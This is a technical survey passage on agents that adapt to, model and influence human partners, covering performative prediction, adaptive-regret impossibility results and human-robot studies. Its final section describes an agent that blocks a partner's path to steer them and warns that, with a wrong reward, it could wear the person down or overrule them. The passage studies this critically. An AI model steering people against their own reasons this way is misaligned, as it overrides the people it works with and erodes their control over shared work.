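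In its simplest form, data aggregation has four steps:

1. The expert plays, and the researchers fit a clone to the recordings.
2. The clone plays and gets into situations of its own.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the right action.
4. The researchers add the labels to all the earlier data, refit the clone and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so bad steering ends in a fall. More laps by the human expert did not help an ordinary clone, because the laps were all much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of data aggregation, at one lap per round, the clone no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, ordinary clones got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings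 didn't show what to do right beside one. Data aggregation supplied the missing examples in both games.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) applies the idea to a controller that plans with a learned model, which is closer to the case of an agent planning with a model of a person. Such a controller also tends to steer toward rarely recorded situations where its model is too optimistic. In each round, the method collects half its new data by running the current policy and half from a separate source of useful situations, such as expert demonstrations. It then refits the model to all the data collected so far and plans again.

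One round of refitting would probably produce an agent that no longer leaves dishes beside the pot, because the new recordings would show newcomers ignoring them. If the developer kept recording until people worked out what the dishes were for, the next agent might still leave them there.

Both methods assume that what they are learning stays the same from round to round. The kart expert steers the same way in round 15 as in round 1. Ross and Bagnell tested their method on a simulated helicopter, which obeys the same physics whichever controller flew it last. But a cook who has spent a week with the previous agent may no longer behave as they did in the older recordings.

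Pooling old and new data can then produce a model that fits nobody. In the onion game, which gives 10 points a round for passing together and 6 for carrying together, 30 percent of newcomers pass. With an agent that always carries and an adaptability of 0.5, people pass in about 3 percent of the rounds in a 20-round session. A model fitted to equal amounts of both kinds of recording predicts passing 16.5 percent of the time, which is too low for newcomers and too high for people who know the agent.

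### Stable points and optimal points

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. They worked out what happens when someone keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced.

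Their theory separates two properties that are easy to confuse. Applied to agents, A is stable if it is a best response to people as they behave with A:

J(A, H(A)) ≥ J(A′, H(A)) for every other agent A′.

It is optimal if no other agent would earn more after people had responded to that other agent:

J(A, H(A)) ≥ J(A′, H(A′)) for every other agent A′.

Retraining leaves a stable agent unchanged, so the loop stops when it reaches one. It doesn't check whether that agent is optimal, meaning that its missed gain G(A) is zero.

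A simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows how far apart the two can be. A forecaster announces that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ. The announcement changes the actual probability of heads to 0.6 + 0.3θ. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the forecaster wants to minimize the average squared error.

| Forecaster | θ | Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
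|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.10 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Each retraining sets the forecast to the frequency seen after the previous forecast. θ therefore goes from 0.1 to 0.13 to 0.139 and settles near 0.143, where the forecast is exactly right. The forecaster would do even better by exaggerating, because that makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining never leads to an exaggerated forecast, because it always matches the forecast to the last frequency seen.

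Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The number ε measures how strongly people respond. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the resulting data differ by at most εd. The other two numbers describe the loss, the error that training minimises. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change, and γ is the least amount the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If two developers start from different models and both retrain, each round multiplies the distance between their models by at most εβ/γ, so they converge to the same model when this factor is below 1. In the coin example, each round leaves 30 percent of the remaining distance. For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues also give a case where retraining fails to converge without it.

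Under the same theory, if the loss is strongly curved and changes only gradually with the data, the distance between any stable point and any optimal point is at most proportional to ε. So when people barely respond to the model and ε is small, retraining ends close to the best result. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the only stable point has the highest loss of any model, which can happen even when ε is small enough for retraining to converge.

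If people respond abruptly, there may be no stable point. Suppose a traffic app forecasts how full a road will be, from 0 to 1. Everyone avoids the road if the forecast is above 0.5, and everyone takes it otherwise. If the app retrains on only the latest day, its forecasts will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on all the days so far, it will forecast 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and gradually settle at 0.5. Pooling the data makes the model slower to reflect changes in behaviour, but here that slowness stops the cycle.

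*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a much more general result about learning methods that have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. Running such a method and then picking one of its successive models at random for each use gives a stable mixture, however people respond. A single stable model may not exist, or may be impractical to compute. The 2020 theory assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour, but the newer result also covers data that depend on every model people have met. For example, people who have carried onions for a month are unlikely to respond to a passing agent as newcomers would.

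### A loop that stops at 6

In the onion game, the recordings of newcomers lead the first agent to carry. With an adaptability of 0.5, people soon carry too, so the refitted model predicts carrying in about 97 percent of rounds. The best response is again to carry, so the loop stops with the team earning 6 points a round.

Every check the developer is likely to make will now come out well. The model predicts people accurately, the agent earns what its training promised, and retraining changes nothing. The only sign of trouble is in the forecasts for the plan the agent isn't following. These are the totals for a session of 20 rounds:

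| The agent commits to | Forecast from the first model | Forecast from the refitted model | Actual result with newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 60 | 6 | 186 |
| Carrying | 84 | 116 | 116 |

Refitting has corrected the forecast for carrying but made the one for passing much worse. The new recordings come from people who had adapted to a carrying agent and hardly ever passed. The model treats this as a fixed trait of people, when it is partly a result of the agent's choice to carry. A developer who compares the forecasts will be more confident in carrying than before.

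If more than 37.5 percent of people had passed in the original recordings, the first agent would have passed as well, and the loop would have stopped at 10. Passing and carrying are both stable, and the starting data determine which one the team gets. Better prediction doesn't help with this. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, however the predictions affect people, and shows that they are often undesirable. Refitting can be just as unhelpful when people's goals conflict with the agent's, as with the car that kept yielding to drivers who had learned to go.

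### Retraining agents that act over many steps

The convergence condition above doesn't cover the onion game, because the agent's average reward is linear in its probability of passing, which makes γ zero. This linearity also makes the agent's best response jump from always carrying to always passing when the share of people who pass crosses 37.5 percent. The loop converged anyway, but in other games such jumps could keep it cycling.

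Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, carried the theory over to agents that act in sequence. They let the agent's policy change both the rewards and the way one situation leads to the next, and they supply the missing curvature with an extra term in the training objective. As *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it, each round looks for the policy that maximises

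Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) − (λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)²,

where r is the reward observed with the last agent and d(s, a) measures how often the new one will be in situation s and take action a. The penalty discourages the agent from concentrating on a few actions, so its policy changes gradually as people change. With a large enough λ, and people who respond mildly enough, retraining converges to a policy that is stable for this objective.

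With the penalty set at λ = 12 and people who always carry, the agent in the onion game would pass a quarter of the time, and the team would earn 4.5 points a round instead of 6. The penalty also does nothing to make a stable policy optimal.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm tries slightly altered versions of the current policy, measures the reward each gets in the environment it produces, and changes the policy in the direction that increases the reward. The machine in the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues improved its results with people in much the same way. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets close to the optimum in a reasonable amount of computation, assuming that people's behaviour varies smoothly with the policy and that every situation keeps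 occurring. This optimum is for the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and the bonus has to be large compared with the effect of people's responses. A large bonus might make an agent hard for people to predict.

In the onion game, small alterations point the wrong way. Suppose people always make the best reply to an agent that passes with probability a. They carry while a is below 0.375 and pass when it is above, so the team earns

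6(1 − a) for a < 0.375, and 10a for a > 0.375.

As a carrying agent begins to pass more often, the team's reward falls from 6 to 3.75 before it climbs to 10. An agent that only tries small changes goes back to carrying when the reward falls. Chen and Huang's conditions are meant to rule out such dips.

Other recent work seeks stability under weaker assumptions. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, extend the theory to several agents that learn independently, but still assume that small policy changes have limited effects. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this assumption fails when partners play best responses, because best responses can change abruptly.

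Mandal shows that a learner can do without the assumption if it aims only for a mixture of policies that no small change would improve, given the behaviour that each policy in the mixture produced. Larger changes might still improve it. An agent's policy affects which situations it encounters, so a plan that leads somewhere new can look worthless when the learner judges it only by the situations the agent encounters now. Mandal constructs a task in which, for every mixture, some other policy would do considerably better, even if people's responses stayed the same. Letting the learner randomise was enough for the predictors that Farina and Perdomo studied, but it isn't always enough for an agent that acts over many steps.

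### Learning during use

An agent could cross the valley by passing consistently for a while instead of just passing a little more often. If everyone now carries, a trial of passing has to last five rounds before its average beats 6 points when adaptability is 0.5, and 23 rounds when adaptability is 0.1. An agent that keeps learning while people use it could run such trials by itself, but it would need to know how long to make them.

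Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether any learning agent can be sure of doing well with a partner who also adapts. The agent knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy, and the two repeat the same game for ever. One of their examples is a game with two actions for the agent and three for the partner. Here the actions have invented names:

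| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an agent is paired with one of two unforgiving partners, Lena or Rob. Lena goes left for as long as the agent does, but if it ever goes right, she works alone from then on. Rob does the same with left and right swapped. The agent could earn 2 every round if it knew which partner it had. If it doesn't know, its first move rules out cooperation with one of them, and its long-run average with that partner can't exceed 1. The best it can do is toss a coin before the first round and stick with the result, which earns an average of 1.5 with either partner.

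Loftin and Oliehoek measure this loss as adaptive regret. Let V(π, φ) be the long-run average payoff when the agent follows strategy π and the partner follows φ, and let E be a set of simple plans, such as always going left. Then

adaptive regret = max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

The first term is what the best of those plans would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start, with the partner responding to it throughout. The coin-tossing agent's regret is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

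Ordinary regret, the kind in Farina and Perdomo's theorem, compares the agent's score with what another plan would have scored against the partner's recorded actions, which amounts to using a fixed model of the partner. When an agent and a person have settled on carrying, ordinary regret is zero, because passing would have earned nothing with someone who was carrying. Adaptive regret, which accounts for how the person would have responded to the other plan, is 4 points a round if the person would have learned to pass. A learner can therefore eliminate its ordinary regret and still earn only 6 points a round.

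### Partners who forgive

Nobody can expect an agent to succeed with partners who never forgive a first mistake, so Loftin and Oliehoek studied more forgiving ones. A partner is flexible if the agent can judge any plan by following it for some fixed number of rounds, whatever happened before. Formally, a plan's average payoff over s rounds must be, on average, within c/s^r of its long-run value, for some constants c and r > 1/4. Lena and Rob aren't flexible, because the value of going left depends on whether the agent has ever gone right.

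An earlier learning algorithm can eliminate adaptive regret with any flexible partner by testing each plan for longer and longer periods. A person with constant adaptability is flexible because, after a mismatch, they take 1/q rounds on average to adopt the agent's way of working, no matter how long they have worked the other way.

But many sensible ways of learning are not flexible. In fictitious play, a classic model of learning in games, each player makes the best reply to the other's actions so far, counting every past round equally. If the agent in the table has gone left 100 times and now goes right, a partner using fictitious play won't follow until the agent has gone right more than 100 times. After 1,000 rounds of going left, it would have to go right more than 1,000 times. A trial of any fixed length will eventually be too short, and the agent will conclude that going right earns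 nothing, when its long-run value is 2.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker kind of patience. A partner is open-ended if each plan has the same long-run value after every possible history, so no earlier mistake does permanent harm. The partner may take any amount of time to adjust. Fictitious play is open-ended in games where both players receive the same payoff.

This turns out not to be enough. The main theorem concerns a game in which each player has N actions, with N at least 3, and the team earns 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm at all, there is an open-ended partner with whom

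adaptive regret ≥ ½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. The guaranteed loss is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows, in a game where the most anyone can earn is 1. With two actions, as in the onion game, this formula gives no loss. Loftin and Oliehoek also tried a measure of regret that excuses an agent's early mistakes, and the same bound applies.

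### Learners that commit and learners that explore

For each kind of learner, the proof constructs a partner that defeats it. The first kind is an agent that eventually commits to one action permanently, like a developer who stops refitting once the results look steady.

The partner starts by playing at random. Against random play, there is some round by which the agent has almost certainly settled on an action. At least one of the N actions has a probability of no more than 1/N of being the one it settles on. After that round, the partner still plays at random, except that it matches this unlikely action whenever the agent has just taken it. An agent that has settled on any other action sees no difference. It keeps earning 1/N per round, while the unlikely action would earn 1. With ten actions, the agent's adaptive regret is at least 0.8, minus a small δ.

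The opposite approach is never to stop exploring, like a developer who keeps trying new agents. Such an agent always switches actions eventually, so a partner who knows its algorithm can work out how long it is likely to stay with the current one. The partner plays at random until that time has almost certainly passed, then begins to match. The agent nearly always switches before the matching begins, so it earns about 1/N, though it could have earned 1 with any action by staying longer. With ten actions, the regret is at least 0.9, again minus δ.

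Longer trials don't help the explorer, because the partner knows about them and waits longer too. The partner also reduces its chance of beginning too early with each change of action, so the agent has only a small chance of ever seeing a match over the whole game.

An agent might also choose at random whether to commit or keep exploring. The partner then uses whichever of the two methods causes that agent the greater loss. Randomising reduces the guaranteed loss, so the general bound is lower than the bounds for agents that always commit or always explore.

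### How much these partners resemble people

The partner that defeats exploring agents is unlike a typical human colleague. It has the agent's full algorithm and uses it to predict when the agent will give up. It plays at random for long stretches although it could match the agent immediately, and it counts as patient only because enough persistence from the agent would eventually get it to cooperate. For some agents, no computer program could make this prediction. Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge this, and leave open whether some program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is itself a program. The theorem also concerns averages over endless play, whereas interactions with people end.

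Loftin and Oliehoek's simpler examples are more lifelike. They concede that Lena and Rob may look unrealistic in a cooperative setting, but they find it reasonable that someone would retreat to a safe way of working when a partner's first moves are unexpected. A cook whose agent blocks the way on the first day might well stop relying on it. People can also behave like fictitious play. After a year of carrying onions, a person might need more than a few odd rounds to believe that the agent has changed.

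The limited evidence from people is more encouraging. In experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, participants behaved much like flexible partners, since 20-second trials were enough for the machine to learn how they responded. People in a kitchen or an office might need far longer, especially if their habits are strong.

The theorem rules out a learning algorithm that works with every forgiving partner without assuming anything about how that partner learns. An agent that treats a person as one more changing part of its surroundings can therefore hardly avoid assuming some limit on how long a fair trial takes. The theorem doesn't show that agents will fail with ordinary people.

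Loftin and Oliehoek propose assuming instead that partners adapt for a reason. In one version, the partner has beliefs about the agent, chooses a strategy that does best given those beliefs, and prefers the simplest when several do equally well. If Lena is certain that the agent will go left, her threat to work alone is pointless, since always going left is simpler and earns as much. If she thinks left and right are equally likely, she has reason to watch the agent and adapt.

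Another version limits how far people reason about each other. At level 0, people have fixed habits. At level 1, they adapt to partners with fixed habits, and at higher levels they account for partners who also adapt. This version could exclude a partner whose behaviour makes no sense as a response to anything the agent might plausibly do.

Loftin and Oliehoek had no algorithm with guarantees under either assumption. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) constructs groups of learning agents that cooperate reliably with one another, but leaves open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with every partner of this kind.

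In the onion game, a much weaker assumption would be enough. If the designer knew that people's adaptability was at least 0.1, the agent could pass for 23 rounds with each of a number of people who were used to carrying, and compare the average with 6.

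## Modelling the person as a learner

A designer who knows roughly how people learn can tell the agent in advance how long to keep passing onions and how much reward to expect from it. Several research groups have therefore given their agents a model of how people change in response to the agents' actions.

Let z stand for whatever can change in the person, such as their current way of doing the task, their goal, or their beliefs about the agent. The model then needs two parts. M(h | s, z) is the probability that the person takes action h in situation s, and L(z′ | z, s, a) is the probability that they go from z to z′ after the agent takes action a. The kitchen and the person together change according to

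T_L(s′, z′ | s, z, a) = L(z′ | z, s, a) · Σ_h M(h | s, z) · T(s′ | s, a, h).

The agent still faces a one-player problem, as it did with the fixed clone, but its action now affects z as well as the kitchen. An action that loses points immediately can be the best choice if it changes how the person plays later. In the onion game, z is either "carry" or "pass", and L is the chance of switching after a mismatch. When adaptability is 0.5, a planner using this model passes, while the agent with a fixed model of newcomers carries.

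Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat a human-robot team as an underactuated system, an engineering term for a machine with some parts that its motors can move only indirectly. The robot can't set the person's actions, but it can plan around how the person responds to its own. To do so, it has to infer z from what the person does, and somebody has to supply L.

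### A person who switches or insists

In 2016, Nikolaidis and another group of colleagues proposed a rule with a single unknown number. In their task, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either towards the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors can then detect the exit, but a newcomer may not realise this. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

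The bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that people judge what the robot is trying to do from only the last k steps, and that after a mismatch they switch to the robot's way with probability α, their adaptability.

The robot starts with a belief about α and revises it after every disagreement. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each value by 1 − α if the person insists and by α if they switch. If the robot starts out thinking five values equally likely, its belief changes like this:

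| Adaptability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After the person insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After the person insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used the same task in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*. They set the reward at 20 for the better direction and 15 for the worse one, and multiplied it by 0.9 for each step of delay. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the task ends as soon as the two agree. Giving in immediately earns 15. Insisting for one step, and then giving in if the person hasn't switched, earns an average of

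0.9 × [20α + 15(1 − α)],

where α is now the average of the robot's belief. This exceeds 15 only if α is above one third. The robot therefore insists once, which is worth 15.75, and gives in if the person refuses, because insisting again would be worth only about 14.6.

In the online experiment, 151 people watched videos of the robot and clicked to choose a direction. When the robot communicated only by pushing, 60 percent of participants changed to its direction, similar to the 2016 result. Another version of the robot could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and everyone who worked with it changed. The two groups' trust ratings were equivalent to within half a point on a five-point scale.

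A robot that could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" did less well. Of the people who worked with it, 79 percent changed direction, not significantly more than with the silent robot, and the researchers couldn't establish that trust had not fallen. One participant wondered whether the robot "was programmed to oppose me". When a follow-up study dropped the words "I think", the share rose to 90 percent, again not a significant difference, and some people still didn't believe the robot.

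Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) applied the model to a robot arm in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. Participants used a joystick to indicate which of two bottles the arm should pick up first. Because only the arm could move the bottles, a robot that maximised task reward alone would ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore subtracted up to 0.32 from the reward for each step in which the robot seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the person. The better bottle was worth 11 and the other 10, so about three steps at the full penalty cancelled the gain from choosing the better one. Joystick movements are noisy, and moving straight ahead is consistent with either bottle, so the robot had to infer the person's goal and their adaptability together.

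The researchers asked each of the 51 participants which bottle they wanted first, then made the other one the better choice. Each person did the task three times. One robot helped people reach the bottle they wanted, and 2 of the 17 people who worked with it changed bottles at some point. A second robot estimated how adaptable each person was. Of the 16 people who worked with it, 12 went to the robot's bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the last attempt. A third robot always went to its own bottle, so it got the highest possible score.

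People gave the robot that estimated adaptability an average of 3.94 out of 5 for trust, significantly more than the robot that never yielded (p = 0.010). They trusted it about as much as the robot that did what they wanted, though with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The comparison with the unyielding robot also has a weakness. The researchers report telling the other two groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs, but mention no such warning for this group. People who weren't expecting the robot to disobey may have taken its disobedience for a fault.

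### Partners who follow different rules

There are only two ways to turn the table, so the designer can list them. In a less structured task, the agent can learn a latent strategy, a hidden summary of how the partner currently behaves. Annie Xie and colleagues did this in 2020 with a method called LILI. Parekh and Losey (2022) extended it to RILI ("robustly influencing latent intent") in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*.

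The RILI robot observes only its own states, actions and rewards. It learns about its partner in four steps:

1. After each interaction, a neural network compresses the robot's record of it into ten numbers, z.
2. A second network tries to reconstruct the rewards from z and the robot's movements. Training the two together makes z hold whatever about the partner affected the reward.
3. Another pair of networks predicts the partner's next z.
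4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that takes this prediction as an input. The policy earns reward over many interactions, so it can learn actions that pay off only once the partner has changed strategy.

LILI uses the same rule to predict every partner's next strategy, z_(i+1) = f(z_i, τ_i), where z_i is the partner's strategy in interaction i and τ_i is the record of that interaction. RILI allows partners to have different rules and to change them. It uses a partner's last four strategies to estimate p, a set of numbers that summarises their current rule, and then predicts z_(i+1) = φ(p, z_i, τ_i).

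In one simulation, the partner hides somewhere on a circle and the robot tries to reach them without seeing where they are. One kind of partner moves clockwise if the robot finishes inside the circle and counter-clockwise if it finishes outside. The RILI robot learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which kept this partner close to its own starting point. The LILI robot stayed inside the circle and never gained that control.

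There were four kinds of partner, and after each interaction the current one had a 1 percent chance of changing to a different rule. RILI came close to the score of a robot that could see the hiding place, while LILI stayed nearer to the score of a robot with no model of its partner. At 5 percent, RILI still came close to the best possible score. When Parekh and Losey raised the chance to 10 and then 20 percent, every learner's performance fell, but RILI remained ahead of the others. At 1 percent, four interactions pass without a change of rule 96 percent of the time. At 20 percent, this happens only 41 percent of the time, so the robot often bases p on a mixture of old and new behaviour.

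Parekh and Losey also had 22 people play the hiding game on a screen. The robots started untrained and kept learning from one person to the next, for 15,000 rounds with each method. RILI caught people 37 percent more often than LILI. Towards the end, people facing RILI hid more often in the half of the circle nearer the robot's starting point, which made them easier to catch.

In a second study, 11 people built towers of coloured blocks, and a robot arm that couldn't see their choices tried to pick the same block each time. The robot had first practised with 10,000 simulated interactions. It matched 10 of the 11 people more often with RILI than with LILI, across 30 rounds with each.

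Both differences look large, but the p-values (below .001) overstate the evidence. The test statistics are larger than 22 or 11 participants could produce, so the tests must have treated rounds as independent. The hiding game also had only one continuously trained robot per method. In the tower study, the researchers asked people to settle on a pattern and keep to it, so the robot did not have to handle the rule changes that RILI is designed for.

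### Fitting the learning rule to recordings

RILI's numbers have no meaning outside the task. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, modelled something easier to interpret, such as a person's belief about how strongly a robot arm responds to their commands. Call this belief θ. The researchers assumed that people choose nearly the best command for their current belief:

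P(u | x; θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u; θ).

Here x is the arm's position, u is the person's command, and Q is the total reward they would get after that command if θ were true. After each step, the belief changes according to a learning rule f_φ, a neural network with weights φ:

θ_(t+1) = f_φ(θ_0, positions so far, commands so far).

To fit the rule, the researchers recorded people using an unfamiliar robot and looked for the φ and the starting belief θ_0 that maximise

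Σ log P(u_t | x_t; θ_t),

summed over all steps of all recordings. This is the behaviour-cloning objective with a belief that moves. The recordings contain commands but no beliefs, so the only evidence about θ is the way people's commands change.

A direct search would be too slow, because each new θ requires working out a new best policy. Tian and colleagues made the search manageable with a linear-quadratic approximation. It assumes that the person expects the arm's next position to depend linearly on its present position and the command, and that the penalties for distance and effort grow with their squares. A simple formula then gives the best command, and the person's actual commands follow a bell curve around that command.

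With one dimension, let the arm move by x′ = x + bu, and let the reward at each step be −x² − u², where x is the distance from the goal. The best command is −Kx, with

K = bP / (1 + b²P), where b²P² − b²P − 1 = 0 and P > 0.

Someone who believes that b = 1 has K ≈ 0.62, so they give a command of about 6.2 when the arm is 10 cm from the goal. If they believed that the arm responded half as strongly (b = 0.5), K would be about 0.78 and the command about 7.8. If a beginner's commands at that distance grow from 6.2 towards 7.8, the fitted rule represents this change as the beginner learning that the arm is sluggish. The formula also has known derivatives, which the researchers needed to train the network.

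The robot then plans with the arm's position and the person's belief as its state. In the study, the arm carried out the average of the person's command and the robot's. The robot's reward was

−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²,

where θ* describes how the arm really behaves, u is the command the arm carries out and u_H is the person's. In other words, the robot tried to correct the person's belief while interfering as little as possible.

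Twelve people provided recordings, and ten others tested the result. They steered a real arm around four goals with hand gestures, while software made the arm lag in one direction. Each of the ten tried one lag with a teaching robot, which exaggerated the lag at first, and a different lag without help, in random order, for about three minutes each. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching than without (p = 0.001), but their ratings of their own performance and of how well they understood the arm did not differ significantly.

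This is a promising result from a very small study. The researchers measured people's commands while the robot was still altering them, so the figures don't measure how well anyone could control the arm alone afterwards.

### Influence learned from recorded games

All of these agents need a hand-written rule, a great deal of practice, or recordings of people learning. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used only recordings of people playing Overcooked with each other. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator or trial games. The researchers' algorithm estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare or absent in the recordings.

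The method can combine pieces of different recorded games. In one, a player changes their mind and leaves a plate on the counter. In another, a player abandons what they were doing and serves a soup because a plate is within reach. Neither player was trying to influence anyone. From the second game, the agent can learn that it is valuable for its partner to have a plate nearby, and from the first, how to create that situation. It can then conclude that it should put a plate near its partner.

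The researchers recorded 20 ordinary games in each kitchen, plus five in which one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to the counters. They then changed the rewards so that a soup counted double if the person delivered it in Asymmetric Advantages, or if it contained only tomatoes in Forced Coordination.

Ten people played a total of 30 games of 400 steps with each resulting agent on each layout. The new agent scored higher than a clone, a clone of only the best games, and an agent trained with simulated partners. In one game, it left a plate beside its partner, who, unlike the newcomers in the invented kitchen, dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The agent had learned this plan from what real people do when a plate is close by.

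In a second experiment, on longer-lasting influence, Hong and colleagues also gave the agent a latent strategy, computed from the last few steps of the game and trained to help predict what would happen next. Tomato soups counted double in both kitchens. In the recordings, one player knew this and the other knew only that they lacked some information.

The agent learned to block its partner's path when they seemed to be going for the onions and to go back to work when they turned to the tomatoes. With the same ten people, it outscored a clone, offline learning without a latent strategy, an offline version of LILI, and an agent that saw the same history but had no separate training to summarise it.

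When the researchers replaced the people with a program that always picked up onions, all the agents scored about the same. This is good evidence that the advantage came from how people responded. The researchers also report that the team earned far more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence because the pots are empty at the start of a game, so some of the increase would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour.

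### When the learning rule is wrong

The rule L is also a fixed model, in this case of how the person changes, so it allows only the kind of change it describes. In the driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, the car had a rule for how drivers respond to it, and the rule stopped working after a few encounters.

The table-carrying robot could make such an error without detecting it. Suppose a person always switches after a second disagreement in a row but never after the first. In the simplified calculation above, the robot insists once, takes the refusal as a sign of low adaptability, and gives in. The team earns 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 after one step of delay, but would have earned 0.9² × 20 = 16.2 if the robot had insisted once more. The robot has no reason to revise its model, because a stubborn person would have acted the same way up to that point.

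An approximate rule can still be good enough, as long as its errors don't change which plan looks best. In the onion game, passing is the better choice for any adaptability above about 3 percent, so a planner that assumes 50 percent when the true value is 10 percent will get its forecast wrong but still choose correctly.

A person's adaptability may also change. While preparing the table-carrying study, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated each person's adaptability in two rounds, the second after the robot had claimed to know the best way to do the task. People whose adaptability was at least 0.5 in the first round tended to move to 1, while some people with low values stayed low. The robot's claim may not explain all of the increase, because the second estimate also reflects whatever people had learned from the first round. Whatever the cause, a robot that treats α as constant would miss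 the change.

LILI's results with people show how a single rule for everyone can fail. In the tower study, the LILI robot reached for the middle block 86.7 percent of the time, while people chose it in only 33.6 percent of those rounds. The middle is the safest guess for a robot that can't predict its partner, because it is never very far from the right block. RILI's more flexible model also depended on its training. It matched only one person less often than LILI did. That person had followed a pattern with RILI that was missing from the simulated practice, but a familiar one with LILI.

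Further learning can repair this kind of error, but slowly. Parekh and Losey asked people online how they would avoid the robot in the hiding game and turned the answers into four new kinds of simulated partner. RILI's score dropped with these partners, then recovered to nearly the best possible level over 1,000 interactions, which is more practice than most people would put up with.

Parekh and Losey also derived a guarantee for new partners. Put the robot's losses on a scale from 0 to 1, and let N be the number of partners in training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss with new partners exceeds the average measured in training by no more than

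√[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where D measures how far training has moved the robot's inferences about its partner from where they started. With 40 partners and 95 percent confidence, this margin is at least 0.26, even if D is zero. The guarantee also assumes that the new partners come from the same population as the old ones. If people learn differently in a new workplace, it no longer applies.

A rule fitted to data can still be wrong if the assumptions behind the fit are wrong. In the one-dimensional example, a person might push harder because they have become impatient, not because they think the arm is sluggish. A fit that allows only beliefs to change would attribute the harder push to a changed belief, and the robot would start correcting an error the person doesn't have. Tian and colleagues warn that, similarly, if people are short-sighted in their planning, the network will compensate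 by learning a distorted rule, and the robot could then influence them in ways nobody intended. The researchers didn't test this. They also fitted one average rule to everyone, and acknowledge that individuals may learn differently.

### Steering people

An agent with an accurate model of how people learn can use it to steer them. The agent that blocked the onions had a reward that counted tomato soups double. Its partner didn't know about the bonus and the agent couldn't explain it, so it stood in the way. The partner shared the reward, so by the rules of the game the steering left them better off.

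If the partner wanted onions because a customer can't eat tomatoes, and the reward left this out, the agent would still block the way. A better model of how people learn would only help it wear the partner down sooner. The team's score would rise in both cases, so it can't show whether a cook has learned something useful or has given up trying to get past.

Hong and colleagues call influence of this kind "a double-edged sword". They argue that people often play badly because they lack information, and that an agent with that information can coach them. But if the agent is wrong about the situation or about what people value, its influence makes them worse off. Hong and colleagues cite recommender systems, which they blame for wasted time and political polarisation. As a next step, they suggest making agents properly uncertain.

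The two-bottle example assumed that the robot's bottle was worth one point more. Suppose instead that the robot is right with probability r, and that if it is wrong, the person's bottle is worth one point more. Persuading the person then gains an average of 2r − 1 points. If persuasion takes two steps of open disagreement, which reduce the score by 0.64 points, the robot should try only if r is above 0.82. The original planner does not include r, so it gives way to people who insist and overrules people who are willing to adapt, whether or not they had a good reason for their choice.

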